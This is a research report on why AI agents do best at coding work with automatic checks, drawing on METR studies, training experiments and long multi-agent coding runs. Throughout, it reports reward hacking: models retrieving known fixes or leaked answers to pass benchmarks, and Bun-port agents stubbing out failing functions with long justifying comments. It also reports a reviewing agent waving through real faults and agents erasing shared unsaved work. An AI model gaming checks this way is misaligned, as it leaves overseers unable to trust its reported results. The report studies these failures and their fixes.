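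The team used an agent to grade complete programs written from a specification. Early versions of the grader often read the code without running it, and some repaired the program before grading it. After the team rewrote its instructions several times, the grader picked the best of up to four programs 67% of the time. Training on the programs it approved gave a score of 23.5%, compared with 21.6% for the same number of programs picked at random. Training on all the programs, about twice as many, gave 24.8%, so in this case more data helped more than better selection.

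Real users are another source of feedback. The Qwen Team analysed about 125,000 conversations between programmers and a coding assistant, and treated corrections such as "no, revert it" as negative signals. Only 3.5% of the users' replies were positive, since satisfied users usually move on to the next request. Training on these signals still raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs, from 54.2% to 59.8%.

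The largest gains came from training in a simulated office. Zhang and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on coding tasks together with office tasks involving email, calendars and documents. Programs checked the final state of the office, and a language model judged what the programs could not check. On Claw-Anything, an office benchmark, the model's score rose from 12.0% to 64.6%, while Claude Opus 5, a much larger model, scored 34.7%. The training tasks were made in the same style as the test, so part of the gain probably came from familiarity with that style. On Claw-Eval, a different office benchmark, the model improved from 60.2% to 73.3%.

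Model grading also caused trouble here because the grader was too lenient with invalid tool use. The model's rewards repeatedly collapsed until the researchers added stricter automatic checks and ended a run at its first malformed command. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, also reports, more generally, that training on long tasks tends to stall or collapse when rewards are rare and hard to verify.

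### What carries over from code and mathematics

The shortage of checks outside coding would matter less if training on code made agents better at everything. Skills carry over between kinds of reasoning. Yin and colleagues' maths training raised the code score by 24 points, although the maths problems contained almost no programming. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 83% on a 2025 maths competition, against 70% for the general model built on the same base, but its scores on general knowledge barely changed.

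However, how well training transfers depends on the domain it starts from. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested transfer between maths, code, database queries and general reasoning. Nine of the twelve pairings showed a gain. Maths helped the other three most, and database queries were the most isolated. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) suggests that maths, code and science transfer well because models have already been trained on so much text about them, and further training mainly brings out what they learned from it. If so, transfer would be weaker for work that people seldom write down, such as handling a difficult client.

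Transfer also seems weaker when the model has to act over many turns. *Gym-V* (2026) found that training on one multi-turn game rarely helped with another and sometimes made the model worse. Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers found that a model trained on runs from one coding harness often did poorly in another, even though the work was the same. If training often fails to carry over between coding harnesses, it probably won't carry over fully to office work.

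But some evidence suggests that they partly do. Zhang and colleagues compared training on office tasks alone with training on the same number of office tasks plus coding and command-line work. The best score on Claw-Eval was 76.5% with office tasks alone and 80.3% with the mixture. Code training may therefore help general agents most when combined with some training on general work.

### Learning to pass the check

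Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, including an answer the agent found online. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes an example. Over a weekend, one of the company's models in training improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, which would have put it first in the public ranking. The improvement came from reward hacking, and the model's scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump.

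In the Qwen Team's tests on three sets of software bugs, an unmonitored model used suspicious shortcuts in 38% of attempts and passed by using them in 29%. The team then trained the model with a monitor that penalised actions such as searching for the original repair. Shortcuts fell to 1.3% of attempts, and the share of bugs it fixed without them rose from 40% to 61%. In the unmonitored training, the model's performance without shortcuts had fallen sharply towards the end while its overall pass rate stayed high. Reward hacking had made the model worse at repairing code and its score misleading.

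In one early experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 43% of the rewarded runs on feature-building tasks had recovered the answer from files left in the environment. The team removed the leaks. Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers also removed such leaks, but later in training the model found new ways to reconnect to the original repository, so they had to block those too.

Finished models behave similarly. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, of the coding company Cursor, reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the known fix. When Cursor removed the code's history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

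Opus 4.8's score fell much less than you would expect from the 63%. The model had retrieved the repair for about 55% of all tasks, yet it lost only 14 points, so it could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those bugs without looking them up. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, a drop from 87.1% to 73.0% means a time horizon about a third as long. That would be a serious measurement error, but much smaller than the sixteenfold difference between eight hours and thirty minutes.

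The effect can be far larger on long tasks. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The Decoder points out that the second figure is far outside the test suite's reliable range, since only five of the tasks take 16 hours or more. Even the stricter figure is above eight hours, so reward hacking does not fully account for the length of software tasks that agents can complete.

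Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely with the test. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *SpecBench* (2026) reports rates of 70% to 84% on tasks that involve writing fast code for graphics chips, with Opus 4.5 at 84%. The gap between the measured score and real performance also grew as agents took more steps. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the answers from the environment, and nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems. He defines this broadly and includes listing installed software, which an honest programmer might also do.

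*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites conflicting studies on whether better models cheat more. But a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck will cheat most on long, difficult tasks, where people are also least able to check every step.

### Whether labs simply invested more in coding

AI agents may be best at coding because AI companies have focused on it. The companies had good reasons to, since their own engineers use coding agents every day and software companies pay for them. Epoch AI raises this as a possible explanation for its own results, noting that labs had deliberately targeted programming and maths.

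Zhang and colleagues' experiment partly supports this explanation. Their training set contained fewer office tasks than bugs to fix, yet the Claw-Anything score rose by 53 points and the bug-fixing score by only about one. The model had more room to improve at office work, and its earlier training had surely focused far more on coding. Still, this kind of training clearly improved office work once someone had built an office that a program could reset and grade.

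According to Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents*, Anthropic's Opus models went from 18.3% to 42.5% in about six months on APEX-Agents' banking, consulting and legal tasks. This also suggests that agents can improve quickly at work other than coding.

But investment itself depends on checkability, because a lab gets more from each dollar where tests already exist. Zhang and colleagues had 5,346 office tasks in total, compared with 800,000 coding tasks for Qwen3-Coder-Next, and somebody had to build the simulated office first. Cheap checks probably gave coding its head start, and spending on simulated workplaces can reduce it. This should work best for tasks such as filing expenses, where a program can inspect most of the result. For a strategy memo, a lab can pay for more graders and better rubrics, but it still has no quick way to find out whether the strategy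 was right.

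## What happens when software and research work is harder to check

A bug fix and a strategy memo differ in subject, tools and how much training AI models have had on similar work, so comparing them reveals little about how much automatic checks matter. Several METR studies reduce these differences by staying within software and AI research and varying how people specify the work or judge the result.

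### Messier tasks of the same length

In its FAQ, METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work. In criticising the time horizon, Witkin quotes METR's original paper, which lists some of the differences. Automatic scoring limits how open-ended a task can be. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, as partners or rivals. Few require the agent to use a scarce resource sparingly, and very few are unforgiving of mistakes.

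To see whether such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues scored all but the very short tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. These include whether a task is novel, whether some resource is limited and whether the environment changes while the agent works.

One task in the suite, which takes a person about 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another. The agent must infer the conversion rules from example files. This is fairly clean work, because the examples define the goal and the agent can compare its output with them repeatedly. The task would be much messier if the data came from a live system that colleagues kept changing, if nobody had written down which fields mattered, and if the agent could load the result only once.

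Among tasks that take people equally long, agents did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier half. In these data, the handicap from messiness stayed about the same size as models improved, which amounts to a delay. If this pattern held for a sixteenfold gap, messy work would trail clean work by four doublings, or about 16 months at one doubling every four months.

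The analysis can't show which of the 16 factors lowered success. It also provides little evidence about work that no program can judge, because even the messiest tasks had an automatic score at the end. The tasks differed mostly in how much help the agent got from its surroundings while working.

A small review of failed runs suggests that this help matters. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures but only two of o1's, while giving up too early accounted for eight of GPT-4's and 16 of o1's. The two sets aren't fully comparable, since o1 solved more tasks and its failures were on harder ones. The researchers also noticed that agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given. An agent that can't tell whether it is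 getting closer to the goal may well stop too soon.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

The messiness scores compare different tasks. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) describes a more controlled comparison, in which staff judged each piece of work in two ways.

The study used 18 issues, which are requests for a fix or a new feature, from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three came from hypothesis. Each issue had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. One issue was a request for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as a family emoji, which a computer stores as several symbols joined together. The maintainers had written 26 tests for it, covering ten kinds of input.

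An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on each issue without seeing the maintainers' tests, which METR then ran on its code. For 15 of the issues, staff also read one of the agent's pull requests and decided whether the project could accept it without substantial further work. They left out runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). None of the 15 pull requests that staff read was ready to merge, including the four that passed the tests. The table gives the share with each kind of problem.

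| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every pull request had at least three of the five problems. Problems outside the core function were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed, so the tests were almost no use for judging the rest of the work.

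With METR's usual slope of 0.6, a 38% success rate on tasks of 1.3 hours implies a time horizon of about 44 minutes, not far from the hour METR had measured for this model. Zero successes in 15 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%, which implies a horizon of at most 14 minutes. The samples are too small for a precise ratio, but with the same model and tasks, changing the judge seems to have shortened the horizon by a factor of about three or more.

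Some of this drop was inevitable, because a maintainer wants tests, documentation and a tidy structure as well as working code, and adding requirements can hardly raise the success rate. But some of the extra requirements are easy to check. A program can find most formatting and typing errors in seconds, yet three of the four passing pull requests contained some. In those cases the agent either didn't run the available check or didn't act on the result. Whether code will be easy to maintain is harder to check automatically, and the agent failed at that too, though less often.

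METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each pull request that passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. These are rough estimates by people who didn't maintain the projects. If they are about right, the agent could have done most of the job even in a run that counts as a complete failure by the stricter standard.

Four passing pull requests are a very small sample. Even if maintainers normally accepted half of such work, they would reject four in a row about one time in 16. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study in which four real maintainers from three widely used Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests by five models. The requests covered 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and the reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code.

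The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model as good as the original programmers would score 100%. On this adjusted scale, approval rates were about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

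An agent whose code was exactly as good as the accepted human code would pass review 68% of the time, however short the task, so it would have no 80% time horizon. This affects how to read any time horizon for work that people judge, because when judges disagree this much, a worker can look unreliable without making more mistakes.

The reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. The approval rate barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many solutions that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. This is the order one would expect if training on tests helped models learn to write working code before they learned to write acceptable code.

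It is less clear whether the gap between the two kinds of score was growing. The maintainers' approval rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but METR calls this result shaky. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

The March study isolates what the tests leave out better than any other comparison here, because the tasks and the code stayed the same. It does not show what agents could do with better instructions. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise the code. Agents in StaminaBench improved so much after seeing test results and trying again that a round of comments might close a good part of the gap. METR says it has not found a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

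The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' normal automatic checks, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The human solutions averaged about 17 changed lines, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do much better.

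### Work that only people can judge

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues covered much newer models and added AI research tasks that depend on judgment. By then, METR's headline time horizons had reached about a working week.

One of these tasks was to design new AI evaluations. The designer of a good evaluation has to choose something worth measuring and foresee how a model might pass without having the ability being tested. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

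That result counts only successes, so it doesn't show how close the designs came to being useful. A sound idea that needs another day's work and a test that measures nothing could both fall short of "useful". To judge how bad a score of zero is, we would also need to know how often the same staff would find a colleague's first proposal useful. Researchers drop many of their own ideas, and the maintainers in the March study rejected nearly a third of the human work that their projects had already accepted.

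In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. The models only had to judge someone else's work, which probably involved little tool use and no long chain of actions, so mistakes had few chances to build up. The poor results therefore point to a weakness in judgment itself.

Such a weakness would hold agents back in two ways. An agent that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one will miss flaws in its own reasoning, so it can't make up for the lack of an outside check. It would also be a poor grader, and labs increasingly use models to grade open-ended work in training. But there may be no agreed right score for a philosophical argument. If the standard is expert opinion, part of the shortfall could be disagreement rather than error.

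The contrast with software is large, but these tasks differ from METR's software tasks in almost every way. Designing an evaluation requires knowing what METR already has and what it needs next, which a newcomer wouldn't know either. It also requires originality, and labs have probably trained agents on it far less than on software. The results are consistent with agents being weaker where checks are missing, but they don't show that the missing checks are the cause.

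The newest models show a similar weakness in ordinary research work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. An employer's standard combines many requirements, some unstated, so a model can do most of a task well and still fall short.

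### An automatic score and a shortage of ideas

If a lack of checks were the only obstacle, agents should do very well at research with a precise automatic score. A good test of this is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) argued in an April note that such contests are especially useful when the task resembles real AI research and has a long record of human progress to compare with.

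In July, METR (2026) used the speedrun to introduce a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

The calculation starts with the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors described how long they had spent on six of their records, and a language model estimated the effort behind the others from the code. METR concluded that each 1% reduction in training time took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. If g(x) is the percentage improvement an agent achieves after spending x dollars, its expenditure horizon is the budget at which

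g(x) = x / 2,500

Six models started from record 78, a training time of just under 86 seconds. Each had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. Their logs showed progress, but it disappeared when METR reran their solutions. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will tend to keep lucky ones. An automatic score is therefore less helpful when it is noisy, even if nobody is trying to cheat.

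The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 broke even at $2,300 and ended with an improvement of about 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 broke even at $3,300 and ended with an improvement of about 1.5%. At METR's rate, spending $10,000 on people would have produced a 4% improvement.

At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, so these horizons are not short compared with the eight-hour figure. But they are small compared with the human effort behind the whole contest, which METR puts at about 1,650 hours, or $250,000. The agents gained less and less from further spending. For the better models, each doubling of the budget added a roughly similar amount of progress, while people's progress had stayed roughly proportional to the hours they put in.

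A good check doesn't prevent this. The average cost of finding an improvement is the cost of testing one idea divided by the share of ideas that work. If a test costs $20 and one idea in 50 works, each improvement costs $1,000 on average. If only one in 500 works, it costs $10,000. Cheap checks lower the cost of each test but don't improve the ideas being tested. Once an agent has used up the kinds of improvement it is good at finding, it can keep testing quickly and accurately without finding more improvements.

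METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches may clear them faster than a person, but running it again won't help it reach the higher ones.

This explanation fits the accounts of the contributors, who spent most of their time on ideas that failed. For one record, the contributor spent about 20 hours looking for an idea and then only three to five hours tuning it. For another, the contributor tried around 30 ideas over three days, and one worked. Both people had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." In most of the agents' runs, by contrast, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost.

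The agents mostly adjusted settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions, many of them different combinations of the same few numbers. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas from the two best models were good enough to merge, but described most of them as "fiddling with knobs", unlikely to help with other models. He rejected some changes that worked only because they fitted the exact target, such as stopping training at the first check that reached it. Counting only what he would merge, METR estimates that Opus 4.8 keeps about 60% of its improvement, leaving roughly 0.9%, and GPT-5.5 keeps about half, leaving roughly 0.5%.

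At least one of the ideas was more substantial. GPT-5.5 measured how long each training step took, noticed a delay in loading data and rewrote that part of the program. The maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the batch. The agent could find this kind of problem by taking measurements, without coming up with a new theory of how models learn.

In some earlier runs, which METR started from record 12, set in November 2024, the agents already had ideas to work with. Opus 4.7 remembered later records from its training and wrote that it would apply known improvements, and GPT-5.5 introduced changes very similar to three later records. METR excluded these runs from its results because that knowledge had probably improved them a lot. The agents could evidently implement known ideas, which makes it more likely that difficulty finding new ones held them back in the main runs.

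In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 hours of chip time to train language models. Agents that used more chip time did not produce better models, by either human ratings or benchmark scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that used about 1,000. The correlations are uncertain because there were only ten agents, and the agents differed in much more than how many experiments they ran.

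The expenditure horizons are rough estimates. Opus 4.8's horizon is $3,300, but it would fall to $120 if a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The harness was wasteful because it gave agents constant access to 32 chips. METR expects a more efficient one to lower the cost, but not to change the horizons dramatically or raise the largest improvement much. Record 78 included some earlier AI contributions, so other agents may already have found some of the easier improvements.

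The speedrun therefore separates finding ideas from checking them better than the judgment tasks do. But it covers only one problem, and most people would also struggle to improve a program that enthusiasts had already optimised over 78 rounds. METR's software tasks rarely require ideas this new, which may be why agents can complete very long ones.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study also did not include the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment from November, gives some idea of the difference a newer model can make. METR gave people eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to help. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The people supplied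 some of the ideas, so the result doesn't show how far Fable 5 would get alone.

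## Long coding runs on record and what kept them going

Several developers have published accounts of coding agents that worked for days or weeks. These accounts describe in detail what people had to build around the agents to keep the work on course, but they are poor evidence of how often such runs succeed.

### Three runs of a week or more

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he had agents translate Bun's 535,000 lines of code from Zig into Rust. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and Bun had recurring crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes.

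In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had agents write a compiler from scratch. A compiler turns source code into instructions for a processor, and this one had to be able to compile the core of the Linux operating system. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that agents built a web browser called FastRender.

| | Bun port | C compiler | Web browser |
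|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 11 days | 2 weeks | About a week |
| Agents at once | Up to about 64 | 16 | Up to about 2,000 |
| Cost | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 | No price given |
| Human involvement | One engineer read the output and changed the agents' instructions | One researcher improved the tests | None, except that Lin could stop the run |
| Main checks | Existing tests, reviewer agents | Test suites, an established compiler | Rust's compiler, web standards, screenshots |
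| Result | Passed every test; 19 known faults appeared later | Compiled Linux; some parts weak or missing | Displayed web pages with visible faults |

The Bun port has the strongest evidence of success. The agents had to pass about 60,000 existing tests on Linux, and similar numbers on macOS and Windows, without skipping or deleting any. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June 2026, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change.

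He estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours. If 64 agents had worked around the clock for 11 days, they would have put in almost 17,000 hours in total. The port finished quickly because the agents could do so much of the work in parallel. That also makes the port hard to compare with METR's time horizons, because translating 1,448 files, mostly one at a time, partly consists of many short tasks.

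The C compiler is a weaker product, although the agents wrote all 100,000 lines without internet access. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites, but its programs run slower than those that GCC, an established compiler, produces with all optimisations turned off. It also relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but new features and repairs often broke things that had worked. The compiler expert Chris Lattner called the compiler "a competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison quotes in *The Claude C Compiler*.

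Two days after Lin's post, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the browser's published code did not compile and that none of about 100 recent versions compiled cleanly. Three days later, after Cursor had added build instructions, Willison (2026) tried the browser and described the result in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. It opened and showed Google's home page mostly correctly, with a huge plus sign beside the search button.

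Lin explained some of the broken versions in an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. He had let agents save code with small errors because requiring every version to compile would have kept thousands of agents waiting for one another. He said that agents usually fixed the errors a few changes later and that the error rate stayed stable. This trade-off is reasonable during a run, but it doesn't justify publishing a version that nobody could build.

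The code also seems to be poor. Software Improvement Group rated it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability in *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), which puts it in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees, though the firm sells this kind of analysis. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent and produced a working page renderer in 20,000 lines. FastRender had well over a million lines by then. The two programs may not do the same amount, but counts of agents and lines of code are a bad guide to how much a run achieved.

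### The thirty-hour run

The best-known long run is the least documented. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that the model stayed focused for more than 30 hours on complex tasks, but doesn't name a task, a cost or a way of checking the result. Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) adds that the model built a whole application with minimal oversight, and that the earlier Opus 4 could work alone for only seven hours. Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone* describes the application as a chat program similar to Slack, with about 11,000 lines of code.

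METR first estimated the same model's 50% time horizon at about two hours, meaning it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. This is compatible with the 30-hour figure, which is how long the model ran. A chat program also divides into features such as channels, messages and search, which an agent can build and test one by one. A model with a short time horizon can complete a long list of such features if it keeps track of what it has finished and catches its mistakes before they affect other features.

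All of these accounts of success come from companies that sell coding agents. Sumner and Carlini work for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and Lin works for Cursor. Readers don't know how many similar projects the companies tried and never wrote about. Carlini does describe his earlier attempts at the same compiler. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce one that worked, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but failed on every large real program. SWE-Marathon is a better guide to the failure rate because it set its projects in advance, and no agent passed more than 30% of its runs.

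### A specification and something to compare with

The agents in the Bun port had the old program as a specification, but they still needed rules for translating it. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common Zig pattern into Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. Agents then recorded how long each piece of data in the whole program had to stay in memory. Sumner tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

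A gap in the specification can go unnoticed for a long time. Lin gave his agents the official web standards but didn't tell them which parts of the browser they had to write themselves. They used an outside library for page layout, and another for JavaScript because other agents hadn't finished the browser's own version.

A plan with too much detail can also do harm. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) describes an early Anthropic harness that listed hundreds of features at the start, so later sessions had to carry out design decisions that had turned out to be wrong. In a newer version, a planning agent describes the product only in broad terms. Before each stage, the agent that writes the code and the agent that checks it agree on what counts as finished. They agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor of a video game maker.

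Carlini spent most of his effort on tests, and he warns that agents will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect. He had the most trouble when the agents started to compile Linux. Hundreds of small tests had given each agent its own failure to work on, but Linux was a single test of whether the system started, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

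He solved this by using GCC for comparison. A new test compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If Linux then worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If Linux failed, the test recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again to narrow the search. Different agents could now work on faults in different files. They still had to look separately for pairs of files that worked alone but failed together.

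The Bun agents also found a way to meet a target without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to make everything compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments justifying the workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

Much of the work on the port was getting the code to compile and pass its tests. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days. At first nothing compiled. By Sumner's count, one round of reorganisation exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents grouped by file and worked through. When the full test suite first ran on Bun's servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later the number was down to 23, and a day and a half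 after that every test passed on Linux.

Even a million automatic comparisons missed some mistakes. Most of the 19 faults came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. For example, code inside Zig's "assert" check runs in every version of a program, while code inside Rust's "debug_assert" is left out of the version users receive. An agent replaced "assert" with "debug_assert" around a line the program needed, so the program worked for developers but broke for some users.

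### Small changes that agents can undo

Programmers save their work in commits, which record each change so that anyone can return to an earlier version. Sumner's agents made 6,778 commits in 11 days. In the routine Prabaker and Wilson describe, the agent starts the program and confirms that it works, picks one unfinished feature, builds it, tries it in a browser, and commits the change only if it passes. If the attempt fails, the agent loses only its work on that feature.

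The routine works less smoothly when agents share files. About two minutes into the full Bun translation, one agent ran a command that set aside all unsaved changes in the shared folder, and another ran one that erased them. Sumner banned every version-control command except the one for saving a specific file, then gave the agents four separate copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

Near the end of their project, Carlini's agents kept committing changes that broke older features. He added automatic checks that blocked such changes. Since September 2025, Claude Code has also saved checkpoints during a session, so a user can return to the state before a mistake.

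### Keeping track of the work

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and a run of several days produces far more than that. Carlini dealt with this by splitting the work across nearly 2,000 sessions. A simple loop opened a new session whenever the last one ended, so the agent never waited for a reply, though an agent once shut down its own loop by accident.

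Each session began with no memory of the earlier ones, so the agents kept notes on disk about the state of the project, what remained to be done and which approaches had failed. An agent claimed a task by creating a text file with the task's name, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. Prabaker and Wilson recommend keeping the feature list in a structured data format, because models are less likely to overwrite it than an ordinary text document.

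The other approach is to let one session continue and replace its older text with a summary. This is simpler, but the summary may leave out a detail that matters hours later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps a complete record of the session outside the context window, so the agent can reread the original.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it came close to what it treated as its context limit, even after the harness had summarized the history to shorten it. Starting a new agent with a written handover solved the problem. This behavior had largely disappeared in Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's engineers found that the restarts no longer helped. Some of the supports people build around agents are therefore temporary fixes for a particular model, not permanent requirements for long runs.

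### Giving different agents different jobs

Lin first gave all his agents equal status and had them claim tasks through a shared file. They held their claims too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. When he made the claims more flexible, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. The system worked much better once some agents planned, others carried out single tasks and another judged at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The next cycle began with fresh agents, which reduced drift.

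A separate reviewer helps because agents tend to approve their own work. In the Bun port, two other agents looked for faults in every change without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. But a separate reviewer can still be too lenient. In experiments at Anthropic, an early reviewing agent found real faults, decided they didn't matter much and approved the work. An engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times before its judgments seemed reasonable.

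The same experiments compared a single agent with a team made up of a planner, a builder and a reviewer. Both used the same model and the same one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked right, but the characters in the finished game did not respond to the keyboard. The team's game was playable, although a wall too high to jump over blocked the way. The team's run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times the cost of the single agent's run. With only one run of each, it is impossible to know how much of the improvement came from separating the jobs and how much from spending more.

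### The same supports for a negotiation or a trip

A company might ask one general-purpose agent to negotiate next year's packaging contract and another to arrange a trip for six people through four countries.

Both agents would benefit from keeping notes on disk, where the first could record every offer and the second every booking reference. Fresh agents would also help, for example by researching rival suppliers or reading a draft email before it goes out. Summaries are riskier here than in software. A coding agent that forgets how a function works can open the file again, but if a supplier mentioned a possible discount on the phone and the summary leaves it out, there may be no other record.

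The company can only partly specify the negotiation in writing. It can set a maximum price and a latest delivery date, but the value of goodwill with the supplier is much harder to write down, and the managers may not know what they think until they see a particular offer. The trip is easier to specify, since dates, budgets and dietary needs fit in a list, but the six travellers may still disagree about whether a cheaper flight justifies leaving at five in the morning.

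The negotiation has almost no counterpart to a test suite. A program can add up the prices and check that the contract contains the right clauses, but it can't determine whether a 4% discount was the best the supplier would accept. There is also no equivalent of GCC, which Carlini's agents could run as often as they liked to get a correct result for comparison. A reviewing agent could criticise the negotiator's arguments, but it would have no more information about the supplier's lowest price than the negotiator did.

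A program can check much of the trip, including whether each connection leaves enough time, whether the hotel dates match the flights and whether the total is within budget. Unlike a coding agent's tests, which normally give the same result a day later, these checks can go out of date because prices and seats change while the agent works. A plan that passed an hour ago may no longer be available.

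Neither the travel agent nor the negotiating agent can fully undo its actions the way a coding agent can undo a commit. The travel agent can prefer refundable fares and leave the final payments until the whole plan fits together, which would give it some of the same benefit at a higher price. Once the supplier has read that the company would pay $90,000, the negotiating agent can't take that information back. It can only draft offers privately and ask a person to approve them, and then that person's working hours limit how long it can run unattended.

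The supports missing from open-ended work are therefore mostly the ones that catch and repair mistakes. Those that help an agent remember and divide up its work carry over fairly well. A general-purpose agent with a good memory could work on the negotiation for eight hours, but it might spend seven of them building on a misreading of the supplier's first email.

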